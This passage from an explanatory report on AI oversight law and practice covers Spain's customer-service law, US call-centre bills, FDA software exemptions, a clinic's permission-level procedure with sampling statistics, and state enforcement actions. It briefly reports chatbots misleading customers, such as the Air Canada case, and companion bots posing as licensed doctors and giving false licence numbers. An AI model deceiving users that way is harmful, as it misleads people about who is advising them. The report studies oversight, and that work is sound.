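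One remedy is to have specialist supervisors watch for trouble and step in sooner. Wang and colleagues warn that these workers might burn out from dealing only with customers the AI has failed, and gradually lose their knowledge of ordinary customer problems.

### The right to reach a person

Some laws regulate the contact itself, whatever the AI is allowed to do. Spain's *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), one of the most detailed, bans automated answering as the only channel for customer service. A customer dealing with a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any point. That person must answer in real time and give their name or other identification at the start. If the customer is still unhappy, they can ask for a supervisor, and the company can't end a call because the wait has become too long.

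The law requires companies to answer 95 percent of requests to speak to a person "on average" within three minutes. The wording is ambiguous. If only the average counts, some customers could wait ten minutes as long as enough others get through immediately.

Companies must prove that they comply, and most need a yearly outside audit of their service figures. The law covers large companies and basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms, but banks and insurers mostly follow their own sector's rules. The binding text allows twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide for businesses, gives the deadline as December 28, 2026.

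Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance also gives consumers a right to human help when a company uses tools such as chatbots to explain a contract.

The United States has no general right of this kind. The Keep Call Centers in America Act would create one, according to TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025). Companies would have to tell customers at the start of a conversation if they were dealing with AI or someone abroad, and transfer them to a person in the United States on request. Companies would also have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission each year that they had made these disclosures.

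The bill is partly about jobs. Senator Gallego's office says it would also create a public list of employers that move call centres abroad and make those employers ineligible for new federal awards. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 29, 2025, the day it was introduced, according to GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). In June 2026, the unofficial tracker WTFVote still listed that as the latest action on its page *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*.

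The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, has proposed similar rules for foreign call centres. Its *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) would require phone, cable and satellite television companies to tell customers when a call is handled abroad, and to transfer it to a US centre on request. These duties depend on where the call centre is, so a company could comply and still use AI.

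In 2024 the FCC also ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" voices under the law on robocalls, so companies generally need a person's consent before calling with one. The ruling doesn't stop a company from having AI answer when a customer calls.

### Who each kind of rule protects

A right to reach a person helps most when the AI has wrongly refused something. A cap would do nothing for the 100 customers whose refunds the shop's AI turned down, but a staff member with the authority to overturn those decisions could help them. Spain's article on personal attention sets a time limit for answering but doesn't say what the person answering must be able to decide. A company's rules should let that person pay any refund that the AI could have paid.

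This right also serves customers who simply prefer to deal with a person, as some therapy patients do. The lower ratings at Taobao suggest that many customers have this preference, though customers rated only 17 percent of the chats in the study.

But customers have to realise that they need help. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of the first booking to find out how large the discount might be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying after travel, and Moffatt had no reason to ask because the chatbot had already answered that question. A duty to disclose that the chatbot was automated wouldn't have helped much either, since Moffatt seems to have known that.

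Limits on actions protect people who aren't in the conversation. If a thief persuades the AI to change the email address on someone's account, only a limit on the action can stop the change, because the thief won't ask to speak to a person and the owner doesn't know the conversation is happening.

Some contact rules therefore include limits on actions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026), the FCC's proposal would let only US call centres handle certain sensitive requests, such as password changes and credit card transactions. When a customer has complained about a matter, Spain's law generally forbids the company to cut off a continuing service, such as electricity, over that matter until the company has given a reasoned decision. So an AI system that handles unpaid bills in Spain has to check for open complaints before it disconnects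 anyone, even if it never speaks to a customer.

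## Combining the two rules and checking them in use

Spain's customer-service law mainly regulates contact, but it also sets a few limits on actions. A US law on medical software combines the two approaches more systematically. It exempts certain kinds of software from regulation but lets the regulator withdraw part of the exemption where serious harm is likely.

### The 21st Century Cures Act

Software that counts as a medical device has to meet FDA rules, which for riskier products include a review before sale. In December 2016 the Cures Act removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. The statute's text on govinfo, the US government's document site, defines them by what the software is intended to do:

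- Administrative support covers billing, appointment schedules, checking eligibility for benefits and similar office work.
- Wellness software encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with treating or preventing a disease.
- Patient records qualify if health professionals create or review them, the record system has federal certification, and the software doesn't interpret them to diagnose or treat anyone.
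- Data display covers storing, transferring and showing test results without interpreting them.
- Decision support gives recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one and not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or signals, such as heart traces, doesn't qualify.

So far, this is a category rule. But the FDA can override it and again regulate software for records, data display or decision support if it finds that using the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far the software supports a professional's judgement, whether the professional has a reasonable chance to review the basis for its output, and who will use it and where. It must then publish the finding with its evidence, allow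 at least 30 days for comments and issue a final order.

The override doesn't apply to administrative or wellness software. A footnote in FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) describes the power as covering administrative software too, but the statute's list leaves it out, and the statute prevails. The FDA keeps a separate power over any software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device, though few office programs would meet them.

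So the exemption is firmest for administrative work like the clinic's third task, where an AI system books an appointment nine days out for a patient who feels worse. The FDA's *Step 2* page, which helps software makers work out whether the rules apply to them, labels administrative support "likely not a device".

It is unclear whether the FDA has ever used the override. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes the power in a footnote and cites no order.

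A lack of evidence may be one obstacle to ending the exemption. The government must report on the exempt software every two years, and FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) found more benefits than risks. But it acknowledges that nobody has to report adverse events involving this software, so it may understate the risks. The exemption therefore removes a source of the evidence that the FDA would need.

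The only adverse event the report describes for administrative software was a scheduling failure. If a user of a radiology system added notes to one exam and opened another before saving, the first exam never reached the scheduling queue. The person who reported it knew of no patient harm but warned that such a delay could affect care.

*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* suggests that an override might be useful for software like NarxCare, which gives clinicians a risk score for patients who may need opioids. NarxCare has avoided FDA review despite mounting reports of patients who couldn't get pain treatment because of their scores. However, the article also says clinicians may be unable to review the basis for a score. If so, the software may not qualify for the decision-support exemption, and the FDA could regulate it without the override.

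### Urgency and human review

A clinic can borrow the 2026 guidance's distinction between urgent and non-urgent decisions. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease for a doctor to consider, but it still regulates the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance makes the same distinction between software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain and software that does so for acute back pain after an injury. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

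Human review is therefore a weak safeguard when there is no time for it, however well qualified the reviewer is.

The guidance also treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, even where similar software for professionals would be exempt. The FDA may choose not to enforce every requirement for low-risk products.

European law takes severity into account from the start. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa by default. Without a special order, it rises to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

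The European approach is the better model for a clinic, because the American override leaves dangerous software exempt until someone has gathered the evidence against it. One weakness is that the European approach classifies software by its intended purpose, while the software's real influence depends on how people use it. A clinic can avoid this by grading what its own staff do with the output.

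### A combined procedure

Suppose the clinic uses four levels of permission:

- Level 1: the AI acts alone, and staff check a sample afterwards.
- Level 2: a trained member of staff approves each output before it takes effect.
- Level 3: a clinician approves each output before it takes effect.
- Level 4: a person does the task without AI.

The clinic then sets the level for each task in five steps:

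1. Assign a category. Administrative support starts at level 1, supplementary support at level 2 and direct contact at level 3.
2. Have two people separately grade the worst plausible error, assuming that nobody catches it. A minor error means level 1, a moderate one level 2 and a grave one level 3. If the graders disagree, use the higher grade.
3. Apply the stricter of the two results.
4. Go up one level if the task is too urgent for proper review.
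5. Go up further if the law requires it.

| Task | Category | Severity | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment reminder | Administrative (1) | Minor (1) | 1 | Staff check a sample |
| 2. Insurance claim | Administrative (1) | Moderate (2) | 2 | The biller approves each claim |
| 3. Moving the appointment of a patient who feels worse | Administrative (1) | Grave (3) | 3 | A clinician reads the message before the AI gives up the old slot |
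| 4. Session transcript and note | Supplementary (2) | Grave (3), because task 5 relies on it | 3 | The therapist corrects and signs the note |
| 5. Summary of six notes | Supplementary (2) | Grave (3) | 3 | The prescriber checks the summary against the notes |
| 6. Depression questionnaire | Supplementary (2) | Grave (3) | 3 | A clinician sees every answer as well as the total |
| 7. Referral list | Supplementary (2) | Minor (1) | 2 | The receptionist confirms that each service is taking patients |
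| 8. Reply about side effects | Direct contact (3) | Grave (3) | 3 | The prescriber decides what the patient should do, then edits the draft |
| 9. Breathing exercise | Direct contact (3) | Minor (1) | 3 | The therapist approves a fixed exercise once for each patient |
| 10. Night-time message about self-harm | Direct contact (3) | Grave (3), and urgent | 4 | A clinician on call replies |

The three tasks that the simple category rule wrongly permitted now go to a clinician, and the breathing exercise becomes possible again. However, Illinois law forbids the breathing exercise even if a therapist approves it, and an Illinois clinic should score the questionnaire by hand. Colorado law may require staff to read the whole log of reminders instead of a sample.

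The summary is the most awkward case because a prescriber has to read all six notes to approve it properly, and by then no longer needs it. The clinic could have the AI link every statement to its source, so that the prescriber can quickly check the ones about medicines. But links don't show what the summary leaves out, so the prescriber would still have to skim the notes, and the AI would save only part of the reading time.

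The appointment poses a different problem because its level depends on the patient's message, which nobody has read when it arrives. The clinic therefore still needs its hand-over rule for scheduling messages.

For the night-time message, level 4 helps only if someone is on call. Otherwise, the clinic has only the standard reply and its crisis number.

The procedure can also miss bad grades. The careless manager in the earlier comparison rated both the appointment and the questionnaire as minor. The category still puts the questionnaire at level 2, but the appointment falls to level 1 because both rules now permit the AI to act alone. This is the same gap as in the Cures Act. The second grader should therefore spend the most time on administrative tasks, where the category offers no protection.

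Other organisations can follow the same steps with their own categories. In a law office, calculating a filing deadline is administrative work, but a missed deadline can lose the case. The stricter of the two results puts the calculation at level 3, so a lawyer checks every date.

### Moving a task up or down

A task should go up one level, until the clinic has checked it again, after any of these events:

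- the vendor updates the model or adds a feature;
- the AI gets a new source of data, or another system starts using its output;
- a new group of people starts using it, such as teenagers or Spanish speakers;
- staff confirm a serious error;
- the people who approve outputs stop reading them, which signing times can reveal.

Some vendors update their products every few weeks, and going up a level each time would be tiresome. The clinic can instead keep about 50 saved cases, including its mock sessions and test messages, and run them on the day of an update. If the outputs are still acceptable, the task stays at its level while staff check a fresh sample. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a similar problem for regulators, who have not settled when a change to a certified learning system requires a new assessment.

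The clinic should have evidence before it moves a task down. It first decides what rate of bad errors it could accept, then checks enough outputs to rule out a higher rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The rates and volumes below are invented.

| Severity | Highest acceptable error rate | Flawless checks needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% | 60 | Referral lists at 30 a month: two months |
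| Moderate | 1% | 300 | Insurance claims at 400 a month: about three weeks |
| Grave | 0.1% | 3,000 | Note summaries at 100 a month: two and a half years |

In practice, a small clinic will never move a grave task down this way, because the vendor will update the software long before the count reaches 3,000. That outcome seems right. Utah's prescription pilots also loosen supervision in stages, but after far fewer checks.

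Requiring zero errors can be too strict for less serious tasks. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5 percent on claims, half of what the clinic would accept, would still have a 78 percent chance of making at least one error in 300 claims. The clinic can allow for this by extending the check to about 475 claims and accepting one error.

Someone with no stake in the savings should judge the evidence, and the guarantee of a human therapist stays in place regardless of the error rate.

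### What a clean sample can prove

Once a task is running at level 1, the clinic depends on samples to check it. A larger service's AI might handle 20,000 conversations a month. Staff read 300 chosen at random and find no violations of the rule.

If the true violation rate were 1 percent, each conversation would have a 99 percent chance of being clean, and the probability that all 300 were clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so 1 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get the same answer. But with 20,000 conversations a month, a 1 percent rate could still mean 200 violations.

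| Conversations read | Violations found | Upper bound on the rate | Possible violations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 315 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% | 420 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 20 |

These bounds assume that the readers notice every violation. If they notice only 80 percent, a clean sample of 300 gives about as much evidence as 240 perfect readings, and the bound rises to 1.25 percent, or 250 conversations.

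A random sample also provides little information about rare situations. Suppose 4 percent of the conversations, or 800 a month, contain something urgent. The sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. Even if the AI handled all 12 correctly, it could be mishandling up to 22 percent of urgent conversations, or about 175 a month.

The service should therefore draw a second sample from conversations that mention health or that the AI passed to staff. If 300 of those are clean, the bound for that group is 1 percent. The first sample is still necessary because some patients describe an emergency in words that a search would miss. A new user group also needs its own sample. If Spanish speakers make up 5 percent of users, a random sample of 300 conversations will include only about 15 of theirs.

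Clean samples from different months can be combined, as long as nothing has changed. Twelve clean monthly samples of 300 would bring the bound below 0.1 percent, but a major update restarts the count. The imagined clinic has only 500 scheduling messages a month, so it can skip most of this and read them all.

### Whether the labellers agree

Two people should label each sampled conversation without seeing each other's answers. They should record whether the AI stayed within its permitted task and how much harm any error could have done. They should see the patient's messages as well as the AI's.

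Suppose they label 300 conversations as follows:

| | Second labeller: violation | Second labeller: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: violation | 2 | 4 |
| First labeller: no violation | 4 | 290 |

They agree on 292 conversations, or 97 percent. But two people who each flagged 2 percent of conversations at random would agree on about 96 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.32, far below the 0.8 that Eide and Holt require for safety-critical abilities.

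Eide and Holt warn that kappa can fall towards zero when nearly every case is safe, even if the raters rarely disagree. It is also unstable, and would have been 0.66 here if the labellers had agreed on four of the six violations each flagged instead of two. Eide and Holt want evaluators to publish the raw counts and calculate a second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, but alpha also corrects for chance and would be about as low in this example. The raw counts are more informative because they show that each labeller flagged six conversations and the other agreed with only two.

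A fairer test of the labellers uses a separate set of perhaps 100 conversations, about half of which break the rule, so that violations are common enough for kappa to be meaningful. Eide and Holt ask for at least three evaluators where safety is critical, which a hospital could manage but a small clinic probably couldn't.

The disagreements can also show what is wrong with the rule. If most of them are about the AI writing "I'm sorry to hear that", the policy needs to state whether this counts as emotional support. Until a third person has settled a disagreement, the clinic should count the conversation as a violation, which in this example gives ten violations instead of two.

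### Enforcement since 2025

There is little public evidence of fines under the state therapy laws. The Illinois Act lets the regulator investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected violation", so it doesn't have to wait until a patient is harmed. The regulator must hold a hearing before it imposes a fine. The order imposing the fine then has the force of a court judgment, and the offender has 60 days to pay.

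Lopopolo's July 2026 comparison of six states gives the maximum fines but no example of a fine under the Illinois or Nevada law. New York, which requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of self-harm, can impose fines of up to $15,000 a day. Utah's fines for breaking its disclosure and privacy rules reach $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 in court. The lack of reported fines is only weak evidence that nobody is enforcing these laws, since they are new and regulators may settle some complaints privately. Some apps also blocked users in Illinois, so the ban there has had an effect even without a known fine.

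The best-known actions rely on older statutes. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, which both let people chat with custom AI characters, had misled consumers by marketing themselves as mental health tools. He demanded internal records. Lopopolo reports no outcome.

Pennsylvania went further and sued Character.AI under its Medical Practice Act, asking a court to stop the company's bots from acting as medical providers. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that the lawsuit came out of a state task force that had been looking for chatbots posing as licensed professionals since February 2026. White's news organisation, Spotlight PA, then tested other popular companion chatbots, and those on five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. For some of them, the reporter first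 had to create a doctor character by typing a description, so the test is better evidence of what these bots will do on request than of what most users see.

Character.AI had until September 1 to respond to the lawsuit. By mid-October it was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general had filed a notice asking that any sale protect children and consumers, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general worry that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors and would acquire users' private conversations about their mental health. US bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a case that protects public safety, but the state may have to wait alongside other creditors for any money. The status of Pennsylvania's case is unclear.

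### What an inspector has to prove

These cases also show how much the burden of proof depends on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | What the inspector must show | Main evidence | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | The AI did a forbidden type of work | Conversation logs and software settings | The purpose of a conversation |
| Consequence rule | The organisation misjudged the risk or used safeguards that were too weak | Error rates, risk assessments and expert opinion | Whether the judgement was unreasonable at the time |
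| Licensing or consumer law | The company practised without a licence or misled people | Conversations, advertising and the licence register | Whether the company is responsible for characters its users design |
| Combined rule | The organisation ignored its own level, or skipped a re-check | Dated approvals, update notices and samples | Whether the level was right to begin with |

Under the Illinois Act, an inspector has to show that a conversation counted as therapeutic communication, which depends on its setting and purpose. The inspector doesn't have to show that the AI made a mistake. For the ban on detecting emotions, a screenshot of the relevant software setting might be enough evidence.

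A consequence rule is much harder to enforce before anything goes wrong, because the organisation under inspection holds most of the evidence. The Federal Trade Commission dealt with this in September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children. After an injury, hindsight can make a reasonable risk assessment look careless to the inspector.

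The combined rule produces dated records, which an inspector can use to establish a breach without arguing about harm. For example, the clinic is in breach if a vendor's notice shows an update on March 3 and the clinic has no test results from after that day. But a clinic with tidy records could still pass after grading a task's severity wrongly, so an inspector should also pick a few level 1 tasks and grade their severity again from scratch.

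### Is the combined rule too much work?

The combined rule takes more work than a category rule. Two people who each spend 15 minutes grading each of the ten tasks will need five hours in total, and the clinic also has to test updates and read samples. A manager might object to this extra work, and might also object that staff will find two rules harder to follow than one.

The combined rule should still need fewer checks than a consequence rule based on measured error rates, which needs 2,100 for the office and record tasks. The clinic has to check only the tasks on which it wants to give the AI more autonomy. If those are insurance claims and referral lists, 360 checks that find no errors are enough. The biller and the receptionist already make these checks when they approve the outputs, so they only have to write down what they find.

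Complexity is a more serious worry. Zheng and colleagues warn that people may apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it. But most staff don't need to know how the clinic set the levels. The receptionist needs a one-page list of tasks with a level beside each, and an instruction to ask before using AI for anything else. Only the people who maintain the list have to understand categories, severity grades and upper bounds.

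Unnecessary refusals of autonomy are easier to miss. Because the stricter result always applies, an overcautious grade stays in force until someone gathers the evidence to change it. If a nervous manager grades insurance claims as grave, a clinician will have to approve every one, even though the category would have let the AI file them alone. Once a year, the clinic should check for tasks whose levels are too strict, and ask staff and patients what they have had to wait for.

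A therapist who works alone may not need levels. A category rule with one extra sentence would provide most of the protection: "If a mistake could seriously hurt someone, I check the AI's work against the original before anyone acts on it."
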